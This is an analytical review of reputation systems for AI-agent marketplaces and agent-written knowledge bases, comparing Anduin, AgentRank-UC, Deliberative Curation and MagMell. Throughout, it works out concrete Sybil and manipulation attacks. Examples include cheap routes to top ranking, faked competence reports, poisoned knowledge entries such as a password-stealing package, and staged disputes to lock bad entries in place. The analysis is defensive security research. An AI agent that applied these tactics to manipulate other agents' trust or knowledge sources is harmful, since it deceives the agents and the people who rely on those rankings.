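Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains over 157 days, from March to August 2026. The payments totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. The researchers calculated ratings from the 90 days up to 21 June and then checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days.

Few buyers qualified for this test. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, 3,656 paid anyone in the next 30 days, and 813 of those tried a new provider that already had at least two customers. These 813 buyers had an average of 381 candidate providers, so a random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time.

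The researchers also calculated the minimum an attacker would have to spend to put its own provider first for all 813 buyers, who had spent a total of $41,331. For all three flow rules, the weights in the table are dollars paid plus an estimated transaction fee of 1.7 cents per payment.

| Rule | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Share of buyers' spending | Cost of a top-25 place |
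|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage count | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% | $310 |
| Co-users' spending at the candidate | 12.1% | $0.02 | Almost 0% | $0.02 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11.3% | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10.5% | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20.0% | $554 |

Collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products, counts how many co-users have paid the candidate but ignores how much they paid. This makes it cheap to attack with many Sybils that each make tiny payments.

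Anduin's best reported accuracy in its main comparison is 23.6%, using the amplified rule weighted by the logarithm of the dollars paid. It predicted correctly for about 192 of the 813 buyers, compared with 189 for collaborative filtering and 30 for usage counts. Anduin therefore predicts purchases about as well as collaborative filtering, and its advantage is that manipulation costs 23 times as much.

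The 23.6% accuracy and the 20% attack cost come from different versions of the amplified rule. The logarithmic version is probably cheaper to attack, because it gives many small payments more total weight than one large payment of the same amount. With natural logarithms, a payment of $100 has a weight of ln(101), or 4.6. An attacker can match that with 49 Sybils that pay ten cents each, for $4.90 plus fees.

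Counting the different days on which a buyer paid a provider worked even better, with 25.5% accuracy. Ramji and colleagues left this version out of the main attack test because they couldn't put a dollar price on waiting. But waiting may not slow an attacker much under the summed and amplified rules, because a hundred Sybils can each collect one day of payments on the same day.

The $217,539 cost of attacking the usage count is also doubtful. The paper defines the usage count as the number of distinct buyers, but that sum would cover 12.8 million transaction fees, and the data contain only 136,646 buyers. The test therefore seems to have counted payments instead. If it had counted distinct buyers, an attacker could spend about $2,300 in fees to match even a provider that every buyer had paid.

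### Is 20% of the buyers' spending enough?

The $8,259 needed to reach all 813 buyers comes to about $10 per buyer. That would probably deter someone looking to sell bad translations at a cent each, but not someone looking to steal passwords from the buyers' machines.

Targeting a single buyer costs much less. The biggest spender in the group had paid $12,612 in 90 days, and an attacker could reach the top of its list for $291, or 2.3% of that amount. All three flow rules gave nearly the same price, which suggests that this buyer's honest candidates had low scores because few co-users linked them to it. Heavy spending doesn't protect a buyer if few others use both its known providers and the honest candidates. The payment records are public, so an attacker can look up which providers to pay.

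An attacker does have to keep paying. Payments drop out of the calculation after 90 days, so holding first place means renewing them.

The 20% figure also assumes that attackers pay their own transaction fees. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, explain that a service called a facilitator submits x402 payments to the blockchain and covers this fee. Anduin's weights count a one-cent payment as 2.7 cents, so an attacker whose fees are covered could buy the same score for well under half the price. Ramji and colleagues report that the exact size of the fee makes little difference to their results, but that doesn't establish who pays it. Weighting payments by dollar amount alone would avoid the problem and lower accuracy only from 22.8% to 22.5%.

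### What if the attacker owns a known provider?

Anduin's guarantees hold only if the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already pays. If the thief buys the scanning service, the thief's Sybils can pay it as much as they like, because the money goes back to the thief.

Under maximum flow, the rival translation service still can't score more than the $4 that the invoice agent has paid. The summed and amplified rules remove that limit, so each Sybil can add another $4 to the score. At two payments per Sybil, a thousand Sybils would bring it to 4,000 for about $34 in fees.

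An attacker could also do this without buying or hacking an existing service, by selling something cheap and useful until enough buyers had paid for it and then using their payments to promote a harmful service. Regular customers would be much better targets than buyers that had spent only a cent, because with those buyers each Sybil would add one cent to the score and cost 3.4 cents in fees.

A buyer could protect itself by ignoring any candidate whose routes all pass through a single known provider. That would also hide many honest candidates from buyers with only one or two known providers.

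### Does a purchase show quality?

Anduin's accuracy test measures how well Anduin predicts the next purchase, not whether the buyer was satisfied. An x402 buyer authorises the payment before it sees the result, so a payment from a disappointed buyer adds as much to a provider's score as one from a satisfied buyer. Repeat purchases would be better evidence of satisfaction, but 51% of the buyer–provider pairs in the data had only one payment.

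The proof of the attack cost also assumes that no honest buyer has paid the attacker's provider, on the grounds that such a payment would reflect genuine service. But if the author of the password-stealing package charged for it, honest victims would pay, become co-users and raise its score at no cost to the author. A provider that serves customers well for months before robbing them would benefit in the same way.

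Bazaar dealt with part of this problem by linking a buyer and a seller only after the buyer was satisfied. *AgentValve* reserves trust along the route when a buyer pays, releases it after a good or neutral review, and removes it permanently after a bad one. A good review also creates a direct link from the buyer to the provider, equal to the amount paid. Under this design, honest buyers can't have more money at risk than the total trust they have extended to attackers, whatever the attackers do among themselves.

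Malicious buyers can destroy trust by posting false complaints. *AgentValve* requires them to earn trust first by paying honest providers. It also limits the damage, so that each dollar paid can destroy at most $3 of trust between honest agents if routes have at most four steps. But approving a typical payment on Ethereum costs between 4 and 21 cents, which makes little sense for a one-cent purchase. The limit on damage also covers only payments, so it doesn't protect passwords.

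Many x402 payments may not be purchases. Ling and colleagues examined 137 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. About 21% went from a wallet to itself or circulated in a closed loop, and another 64% stayed within groups of wallets that shared a funder or had suspiciously similar addresses. In one group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which sent 98% of the money back to the wallet that had funded the senders. As with the funding groups in the ERC-8004 study, some of these groups may be legitimate, but their payments aren't evidence that independent buyers chose a service.

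Anduin resists this kind of activity fairly well. It removes payments a wallet makes to itself, and a group that only pays its own provider creates no route from an outside buyer. The accuracy test is more vulnerable, because if most of an operator's wallets have already moved to a new service, any rule based on co-users will correctly predict that the rest will follow. The paper doesn't report how many of the 813 buyers belonged to such groups, so its accuracy figures may overstate how well Anduin would serve independent buyers.

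### How newcomers get in

A new buyer has no known providers, so Anduin can't rate anything for it. Ramji and colleagues suggest starting from an approved list, which makes the buyer rely on an authority again, at least for the first purchase. The lack of known providers will affect many agents. Ling and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of the paying wallets on Base were active on only one day.

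Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, also treat payments as endorsements, but start from wallets whose reputations they calculated in advance. As in EigenTrust, a payment from a reputable payer counts for more. A buyer with no history could presumably use their ranking, as long as it accepts their starting reputations.

A new provider has no rating until a co-user pays it. The test excluded providers with fewer than two customers, so it doesn't show how newcomers would fare. An honest newcomer could get a rating the same way as the thief, by paying well-known providers from a second wallet and then using that wallet to pay itself. Anduin would treat the two alike, and the payments would in effect be an advertising expense.

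*AgentValve* formalizes this route. A new provider pays a nonrefundable fee, and a trusted seed extends an equal amount of trust to the provider, up to a fixed budget. Sybils have to pay too, so creating more of them brings no free trust.

### AgentRank-UC: popularity and measured results

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a system that does record whether the service worked. In AgentRank-UC, agents that call other agents report how many calls they made, how many succeeded, and the quality, speed, cost and risk of the results. The system then calculates two scores by a method much like EigenTrust's. The usage score depends on how often other agents call an agent, and the competence score gives more weight to calls with good results. A setting p between 0 and 1 determines the balance:

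combined score ∝ usage^p × competence^(1 − p)

Multiplying the scores penalises an agent that is strong on only one. At p = 0.5, an agent with a usage score of 0.09 and a competence score of 0.01 gets 0.03, while an agent with 0.05 on both gets 0.05. A plain average would give both agents 0.05.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh simulated a clique of 5 to 10 mediocre Sybils that mostly called one another. The table shows the clique's share of the total score for three kinds of task.

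| Ranking method | Clique's share of the total score |
|---|---|
| Usage only | 14–17% |
| AgentRank-UC | 11–12% |
| Competence only | 8–9% |

AgentRank-UC did better than ranking by usage alone, but ranking by competence alone did better still. The honest agents in the competence ranking's top ten were also slightly better on two of the three tasks. This makes it hard to see what usage adds, although Krishanamachari and Rajesh argue that giving it some weight helps when reports are noisy.

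The simulation also leaves out an obvious attack. A real clique of Sybils would report perfect results for every call between its members. The simulated Sybils called one another constantly, but the paper describes no false reports about the results, and its Sybil proof assumes that their competence scores don't change. The proposed checks include comparing the caller's count with the count of the agent it called, and auditing 1–5% of caller–agent pairs. Two Sybils with the same owner would easily pass the comparison, so most of the protection would have to come from the audits.

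Even without false reports, the proven limit on the clique's usage score is loose. If usage passes from agent to agent with a weight of 0.85, as in the EigenTrust examples, and the clique makes up 10% of agents, the limit is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.10, or 86.5% of all usage. If every agent starts with the same score, registering more Sybils also raises the clique's guaranteed minimum score.

AgentRank-UC therefore has better evidence of quality than Anduin, but the evidence is much cheaper to fake. A marketplace could combine them by using Anduin's routes to decide whose reports to believe. The invoice agent would give co-user A's report on the translation service more weight than co-user B's, because A has spent more with a provider that the invoice agent also uses. A stranger with no shared providers would have no influence, so a Sybil would have to spend money with a shared provider to gain any.

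### What carries over to free knowledge

Most tips in cq or Stack Overflow for Agents cost nothing to read, so they generate no payments to base ratings on. Confirmations are the obvious substitute. If two agents both confirmed the certificate tip, each could give more weight to the other's confirmations of new tips.

This copies Anduin's structure without its main protection. In Anduin, a co-user creates the link from a known provider to itself by paying, and the provider doesn't have to approve it. In a free store, a Sybil could create the same link at almost no cost by confirming every tip that the invoice agent has confirmed. Maximum flow would still cap the score of the Sybil's own tip at the total of the invoice agent's confirmations, but that tip could tie with the best honest ones. The summed and amplified rules would set no useful limit on its score.

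Maximum flow can work without payments if honest agents create the links. Traupman cites a scheme that used it to resist Sybil attacks in a simulated file-sharing network. In a knowledge store, the invoice agent could extend trust to a contributor only after that contributor's tip had worked, and the contributor could then pass some of that trust to others. An attacker would have to write tips that helped honest agents before gaining any influence. Since useful tips can now be written for little money, an attacker would probably spend less on them than on Anduin's payments.

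A free store could also use evidence from paid markets. If agents linked their wallets to their accounts, the store could give more weight to confirmations from agents that have paid the same providers as the reader. A Sybil would then have to spend money to be believed, even about a free tip. But linking wallets would reveal to the store what every participating agent had bought, and agents that had never bought anything would have no influence, however good their advice.

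## Deliberative Curation: tiers, weighted votes and disputes

A free store can't rely on payments, but it can let contributors with good records decide what it accepts. *Deliberative Curation*, by the independent researcher Johnson, is a protocol for doing this in a knowledge base that agents write and review. It combines Beta scores, EigenTrust, contributor tiers and weighted votes. Johnson is building part of it into AIngram, an open-source knowledge base.

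### From proposal to retraction

An entry starts in the proposed state and may later be under review, active, disputed, superseded or retracted. Only a program called the orchestrator can change an entry's state directly, and it doesn't vote or write entries.

Suppose an agent proposes the certificate tip from the invoice example. The orchestrator checks its format, compares it with existing entries to catch duplicates, and notifies agents that subscribe to the subject. If no qualified agent objects within a few hours, the tip becomes active. An objection leads to a vote, and an unclear vote leads to arbitration. A trusted agent can dispute an active tip, which is then either confirmed or retracted. The author can resubmit a retracted tip after a waiting period, with new evidence or a substantial revision, but only a limited number of times.

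*Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (Johnson, 2026) describes how agents are notified of new entries. Each subscription represents a subject as a vector, and the system notifies the subscriber when a new entry's vector is similar enough. Agents can subscribe to proposals, accepted entries or both. Retraction doesn't trigger a notification, so an agent that received an entry when the entry became active wouldn't automatically learn that reviewers had later withdrawn it.

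Contributors also set restrictions on their entries, such as the countries where agents may process them, and the system doesn't notify subscribers that don't qualify. In a test with 93 subscriptions, these restrictions blocked 78 of 158 notifications. An attacker could probably use restrictions to keep most reviewers from being notified of an entry before it becomes active, although reviewers could still find it themselves.

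### Contributor tiers and voting weight

| Tier | Condition | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer (Tier 0) | Too few interactions to judge | Propose entries, which go to a separate queue for closer scrutiny; report urgent harm |
| Established (Tier 1) | Enough interactions and a good enough Beta score | Also object to proposals, join discussions and vote |
| Trusted (Tier 2) | A higher Beta score | Also file disputes, sit on dispute panels and, with a special badge, arbitrate |

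Johnson numbers the decision routes as tiers too, so a "Tier 2" vote is open to "Tier 1" agents.

An agent's voting weight combines a local and a global score:

w = γr + (1 − γ)t

Here r is the agent's Beta score, t is its EigenTrust score, and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. A minimum weight, w_min, gives every agent some influence, and a maximum weight keeps any single agent from dominating. Newcomers always have the minimum weight. An agent's r rises when its entry is accepted into the knowledge base or its vote matches the final decision, and falls when its entry is rejected or its vote differs from the decision.

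Good and bad evidence also decay while an agent is inactive, both halving about every 69 rounds at the rate used in Johnson's simulation. Because they shrink equally, r, the ratio of good evidence to all evidence, doesn't change. An agent with 45 units of good evidence and 5 of bad has an r of 0.9, and would still have it after years of inactivity. The weight formula ignores the amount of evidence, so inactive agents keep their influence, although Johnson expects decay to push them to stay active. A dormant trusted account is therefore a good purchase for an attacker.

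Decay can also clear a bad record. An agent with 15 good units and 35 bad ones has an r of 0.3. After 500 idle rounds, only 0.10 good and 0.24 bad units remain, so one success raises r to 0.82. If a score of 0.3 still allowed the agent to contribute, it has in effect whitewashed its record without changing its name. A better rule would keep the Beta score's imaginary success and failure and shrink only the real evidence. After 500 idle rounds, the good agent would then score about 0.56 and the bad one about 0.47.

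### No objection, a vote or arbitration

By default, an entry becomes active if no established or trusted agent objects within a set time. Johnson suggests three hours for ordinary subjects and six for sensitive ones, although another part of the protocol sends sensitive subjects straight to a vote. This default saves work. It also doesn't count approvals, so agents that approve everything have no effect.

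The process depends on somebody noticing a bad entry. If 20 reviewers each had an independent 10% chance of spotting the problem with the password-stealing package, all of them would miss it 12% of the time. If they all ran on the same model and overlooked the same things, they could miss it close to 90% of the time. Objecting only requires choosing a reason from a list, so one hostile established agent could force a vote on every proposal and use up the reviewers' time.

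Before a vote, reviewers may discuss the entry for a limited time. Each then votes +1, 0 or −1 and gives a reason such as "well-sourced" or "harmful". The orchestrator multiplies each vote by the reviewer's weight and adds them up. With the thresholds from the simulation, an entry is accepted if its total is at least 0.6, retracted if it is −0.3 or less, and sent to arbitration otherwise. At least three reviewers must take part.

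Suppose three reviewers with a weight of 0.4 approve the harmful package, and two with a weight of 0.9 reject it. The total is 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6, so the package fails even though most reviewers approved it. If the attacker takes over one of the heavier accounts, the total becomes 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2, and the package passes.

Votes stay hidden until voting closes so that reviewers can't copy one another. The orchestrator can withhold the votes, or reviewers who don't trust it can use a commit-reveal scheme, in which each submits a hash of its vote and reveals the vote after the deadline. They have to add a secret random number before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash the three possible votes and compare the results. Hiding votes doesn't hinder a Sybil attack, since the owner of the accounts already knows how they will all vote.

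An arbiter examines whether the reviewers' discussion was fair, whether they answered all the arguments, and whether anyone coordinated votes. The arbiter doesn't judge whether the entry is true, so a false entry could pass arbitration if it was argued politely. Johnson's own review of how human platforms govern themselves, *From Edit Wars to Agent Consensus* (Johnson, 2026), concludes that judging conduct isn't enough, because a knowledge base without outside verification will accumulate false entries.

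### Disputes, and sanctions for agents without memory

Only trusted agents can dispute an active entry. A new panel with none of the original reviewers decides the case, and it needs a larger quorum and a stronger result than the first vote. Challengers gain reputation if they succeed and lose some if their dispute is frivolous. The protocol also limits how many disputes an agent can file in a given period, so that nobody can wear down an author with repeated challenges.

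These rules favour entries that are already active, which is a problem when advice goes stale. A newcomer that finds the old downgrade tip no longer works can't dispute it. Its only quick option is an urgent report, which Johnson reserves for illegal content, leaked personal data and immediate harm. Small subjects may also run out of reviewers. If five agents reviewed an entry and a dispute needs at least four new ones, the subject needs at least nine eligible agents.

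The protocol also limits how often agents can dispute the same entry. After the last permitted dispute, the orchestrator freezes the entry in its current state and flags it for a human administrator. An attacker with a poisoned entry and a few trusted accounts could use up the limit with deliberately weak disputes, keeping the entry active until the administrator stepped in. The entry's author would also earn a bonus for each dispute it survived. Johnson foresees such staged disputes and suggests capping the bonus, but a cap wouldn't stop an attacker from exhausting the limit.

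Sanctions need a different design for agents because many of them don't remember earlier sessions, so a warning alone might not change their behaviour. The system enforces each sanction itself, starting with warnings and moving through posting limits and suspensions to a ban. It also publishes each agent's status and notifies the operator about serious cases. These measures contain a misbehaving account, but an operator who can open another for free loses only the old account's record.

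Some agents misbehave because they are broken. Johnson proposes to distinguish them from attackers by the pattern of their errors. Random errors suggest a fault, while errors that consistently favour bad entries suggest an attack. A broken agent goes into quarantine, where it has less voting weight and its entries wait in a low-priority queue. Quarantine counts towards a ban only if the operator leaves the fault unrepaired, so an attacker might add random errors to appear broken.

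### What the simulation found

Johnson tested the voting system with 100 simulated agents of seven types. The agents are simple programs with fixed behaviour, and none uses a language model.

| Type | Behaviour | Moderate adversity | High adversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Votes according to an entry's true quality | 40% | 25% |
| Lazy | Approves everything | 15% | 10% |
| Malicious | Manipulates votes | 10% | 20% |
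| Broken | Fails from time to time | 10% | 10% |
| Strategic | Exploits the rules without breaking them | 10% | 15% |
| Sycophant | Copies the voter with the highest reputation | 10% | 10% |
| Adaptive | Builds trust, then abuses it | 5% | 10% |

Johnson ran each setting 30 times. Each run had 1,000 entries over 500 rounds, with five reviewers per entry. An entry counted as good if its quality was at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Precision is the share of active entries that are good.

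| Method | Precision, moderate adversity | Precision, high adversity |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Without deliberation | 0.825 | 0.803 |
| Without reputation weights | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| Without hidden votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| One curator with a high reputation | 0.690 | 0.621 |
| Accept everything | 0.509 | 0.430 |

The protocol also kept 99.4% of the good entries under moderate adversity and 97.3% under high adversity. These figures imply that it let in about 107 substandard entries per run under moderate adversity, compared with 131 for majority vote, and about 100 under high adversity, compared with 136. Many of these may have been only mediocre, since anything below 0.7 counts as substandard and Johnson doesn't report how many were truly bad.

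Hiding votes contributed most to precision. Removing this feature lowered precision by 8.2 points under moderate adversity and 8.6 under high adversity, while removing reputation weights lowered it by 3.2 and 6.9. With visible votes, the otherwise full protocol did worse than a plain majority vote. Reputation can do harm if reviewers see one another's votes, because it gives them a reason to copy the most respected voter. The size of this effect depends on how the sycophants behave, and Johnson has not yet measured it with real language models.

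Deliberation made no statistically significant difference, but the simulation models it only as an improvement in participants' accuracy. Real discussions could also mislead participants. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Cui and Du in which a minority of agents under an attacker's control argued confidently enough to move the others towards the attacker's chosen answer. Hidden votes wouldn't prevent this, because reviewers read the arguments before they vote.

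Sanctions never took effect in any run, so turning them off changed nothing. Johnson also reports that 3.3% of honest and broken agents wrongly received serious sanctions in the moderate setting, and 6.8% in the other. These two statements contradict each other as written, so the percentages probably measure something else.

Johnson also replayed 202,315 human ratings of 1,670 notes from Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. The protocol matched the system's final decision on 98.9% of notes, while majority vote matched it on 99.1%. The protocol did better than majority vote on notes with 5 to 15 ratings, but the 1.5-point difference is three notes out of 198. It did worse on notes with more than 200 ratings, by about seven notes out of 222. Community Notes bases its decisions on the same ratings, so agreement with them doesn't show that either method judged the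 notes correctly.

### The default route wasn't tested

In the simulation, every entry went to a vote. Johnson expects most real entries to become active because nobody objects, a route the simulation doesn't model. The 0.826 therefore measures how well the votes work, while the precision of the whole knowledge base would depend mainly on how often reviewers notice bad proposals. The simulation also left out arbitration.

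The simulation also assigned reviewers to entries at random, with some weighting, whereas the actual protocol lets any established agent review any proposal. If 10% of agents are malicious and the draw is uniform, they form a majority of a five-member panel less than 1% of the time. At 20%, they do so about 6% of the time. When reviewers choose their own entries, an attacker with three established accounts can use all three to vote on a chosen entry, and they could be the entire quorum on a subject with few active reviewers.

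Random assignment would also be a useful defence in practice, but it would need a large enough pool of reviewers on each subject and would lose the benefit of letting agents review what they know best.

### Can 46 newcomers outvote five trusted agents?

Johnson argues that an attacker with m Sybils gains at most about m × w_min in influence, because every new identity starts with the minimum weight. But this limit rises with each identity the attacker adds. If w_min is 0.1, 46 newcomers have a combined weight of 4.6, while five trusted agents at 0.9 each have 4.5. With the simulation's thresholds, if those five voted against an entry, 46 newcomers voting for it would force it into arbitration, and 51 would get it accepted. Owners on Moltbook have 88 agents on average, which would be enough to overrule nine trusted agents. Johnson acknowledges that thousands of easily created identities could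 outweigh the legitimate reviewers.

However, the tier rules don't let newcomers review entries. If the orchestrator enforces this, their votes never count, and 46 newcomers have no more influence than one. But in the proof, Johnson adds their weights "to any vote", which contradicts the tier rules. The tier rule seems the better reading, because Johnson states it twice and it gives much stronger protection. A developer who implemented only the weight formula would leave the knowledge base open to the simplest Sybil attack.

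Under the tier rule, how hard an attack is depends on how hard it is to become established. The proof assumes that each Sybil must make useful contributions that honest reviewers approve. But an entry can become active without anyone reading it, and this still counts as a success for its author. Newcomers' entries go to a queue for closer scrutiny, but Johnson doesn't specify whether a reviewer has to approve them.

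Suppose an agent needs ten accepted entries to become established. Ten successes and no failures give a Beta score of 11/12, or 0.92. If voting weight depended only on this score, six Sybils with that record would have a combined weight of 5.5, enough to get an entry accepted even if five trusted agents voted against it. The attacker would need 60 accepted entries to establish all six accounts. After that, the accounts could also gain reputation by voting with the majority on uncontroversial entries.

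The proof also assumes that EigenTrust with seeds is Sybil-proof, which the five-peer example disproved. Johnson recommends registration costs for operators, limits on how fast anyone can create identities, and detection of suspicious behaviour, all of which lie outside the protocol.

### Reputation for agreeing

The simulation treats a vote as correct if it matches the weighted majority. This helps when the majority is right, but it penalises a reviewer who correctly disagrees.

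Suppose the majority is wrong about a fifth of the entries on some subject. A reviewer who is always right agrees with the majority 80% of the time, so its r moves towards 0.8. A reviewer who predicts the majority's votes gets an r close to 1, and therefore more voting weight. If filing a dispute requires an r of 0.85, the accurate reviewer can't challenge the errors it has found. EigenTrust adds to the problem, because Johnson derives agents' trust in one another partly from how often they agree in reviews.

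Hidden votes stop a reviewer from copying votes in the current round, but not from guessing how the others will vote. Guessing is especially easy for agents that run on the same model.

Under the protocol, everyone who approved an entry loses a lot of reputation if a dispute later overturns it. Johnson also wants to reward dissenters who turn out to be right. But somebody in the trusted tier has to file the dispute, and a new panel, which may repeat the original mistake, has to uphold it. Johnson concedes that the argument for the reputation system is circular. Johnson assumes that honest agents hold most of the voting weight, and then shows that the system strengthens their position. If attackers hold most of the weight on a subject, the system strengthens the attackers' position instead.

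### A global score too small to matter

The two parts of the voting weight are on very different scales. An agent's r is usually between 0.5 and 1, while EigenTrust scores (t) add up to 1 across all agents, so with 100 agents the average t is 0.01. The table shows the weight of an agent with an r of 0.9 when γ is 0.5.

| Number of agents | Average t | Weight with average t | Weight with ten times the average |
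|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.450 | 0.4505 |

In a large knowledge base, being ten times as trusted as the average agent barely changes an agent's vote weight. The weight is practically γr, so the seeds and EigenTrust's limit on closed groups provide hardly any protection. The formula also roughly halves everyone's weight without lowering the acceptance threshold, so entries need more support. Johnson doesn't mention rescaling t or give a value for γ in the simulation's settings, so the results don't show how much EigenTrust contributed.

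Dividing every t by the highest one would put the scores between 0 and 1, but an attacker who greatly raised one account's trust would then reduce everyone else's weight. Using each agent's percentile avoids this, but thousands of Sybils with no trust would push all the other agents towards the top and shrink the differences between their scores. The knowledge base could instead calculate percentiles among established agents only, which would again make promotion to that tier the main barrier.

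Johnson promised a full adversarial analysis in later work, covering combined attacks, adaptive attackers and reputation laundering. The paper's Zenodo record from May 2026 links only to Johnson's two other papers on the subject, and the promised analysis doesn't appear to have come out since.

### A proposal that makes identities cost more

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, November 2026) addresses several of the same weaknesses. It describes MagMell, a network where anyone could publish research and readers would assess it afterwards. Prost has specified the system and tested parts of it on synthetic data, but hasn't built it.

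A new identity in MagMell needs a member to vouch for it, confirmation from an institution, proof of personhood, or recognition from several communities. A member who vouches stakes some of their reputation for a year and loses it if the newcomer turns out to be a Sybil. Each member can vouch for only five newcomers a year, so vouching for 46 Sybils in a year would take ten members. Sybils that survived the six-month probation might be able to vouch for others, but each would need enough reputation to stake.

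Johnson's weight is a weighted sum, so a high score on one part can make up for a low score on the other. MagMell instead takes the minimum of its signals, so an attacker has to look good on all of them at once. An author's rank depends on recognition from independent readers, but suspicious signs, such as untrustworthy endorsers or endorsements that the author always returns, can lower it.

In a simplified linear model, Prost proves that the attacker's gain is unlimited if some mix of tricks raises every signal by more than the mix costs. Otherwise, the gain can't exceed the gap between the attacker's best and worst honest signals. An attacker whose honest signals range from 0.4 to 0.7 could gain at most 0.3. Prost doesn't claim that MagMell satisfies the condition for this limit.

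The simulations compared the minimum with an ordinary average. The table shows how many percentile points a newcomer with one strong paper gained or lost through each attack, before costs.

| Attack | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 generated papers | +3.1 | −10.4 |
| 50 generated papers | −61.4 | −2.3 |
| 20 endorsements from Sybils | −60.0 | +14.6 |
| 400 endorsements from Sybils | −61.8 | +42.0 |
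| 20 endorsements from a collusion ring | −48.3 | −15.3 |

The minimum is much better against Sybils than the average, but it ranks honest authors less accurately. The correlation between their rank and their true quality was 0.51 with the minimum and 0.62 with the average. About 5% of honest accounts fell far enough in rank to need human review. The share was 9.5% among honest people with unusual habits, such as reading very fast.

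The same results suggest a way to attack a rival. If 20 endorsements from Sybils lower an account's rank by 60 points, an attacker could send them to a rival that never asked for them. A human examiner could restore the rank, but only after the damage had begun, and a large attack could leave many accounts waiting for review.

Some accounts could also gain from whitewashing under MagMell. A fresh identity would rank at about the 27th percentile, and 23% of honest accounts would rank higher if they started again. Prost relies on the cost of entry to discourage whitewashing.

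The most useful difference for agent marketplaces is how MagMell judges reviewers. A reviewer stakes reputation on an assessment, and the outcome depends on how independent readers outside the reviewer's community later use the paper and on any attempts to replicate its results, not on other reviewers' opinions. A reviewer who correctly disagrees with the majority can therefore gain reputation, which Johnson's voting rule makes difficult.

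This method is slow and often inconclusive. The system may hold a stake for one to two years. In a separate model of reviewers' incentives, a modest penalty for tying up reputation was enough to make risk-neutral reviewers assess only 31% of the papers they came across instead of all of them. The precision of their criticisms rose from 75% to 92% because they gave assessments only when they had good evidence. But criticism rarely led to a verdict in the simulations, since few people read a paper after it has been criticised. Without a verdict, the reviewer gets the stake back but receives no reward for being right.

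An agent knowledge base could settle many reviews much sooner with repeatable tests like those suggested for cq. If a reviewer who rejected the downgrade tip attached such a test, the orchestrator could run it within minutes and adjust every voter's reputation based on the result, regardless of how the majority voted.
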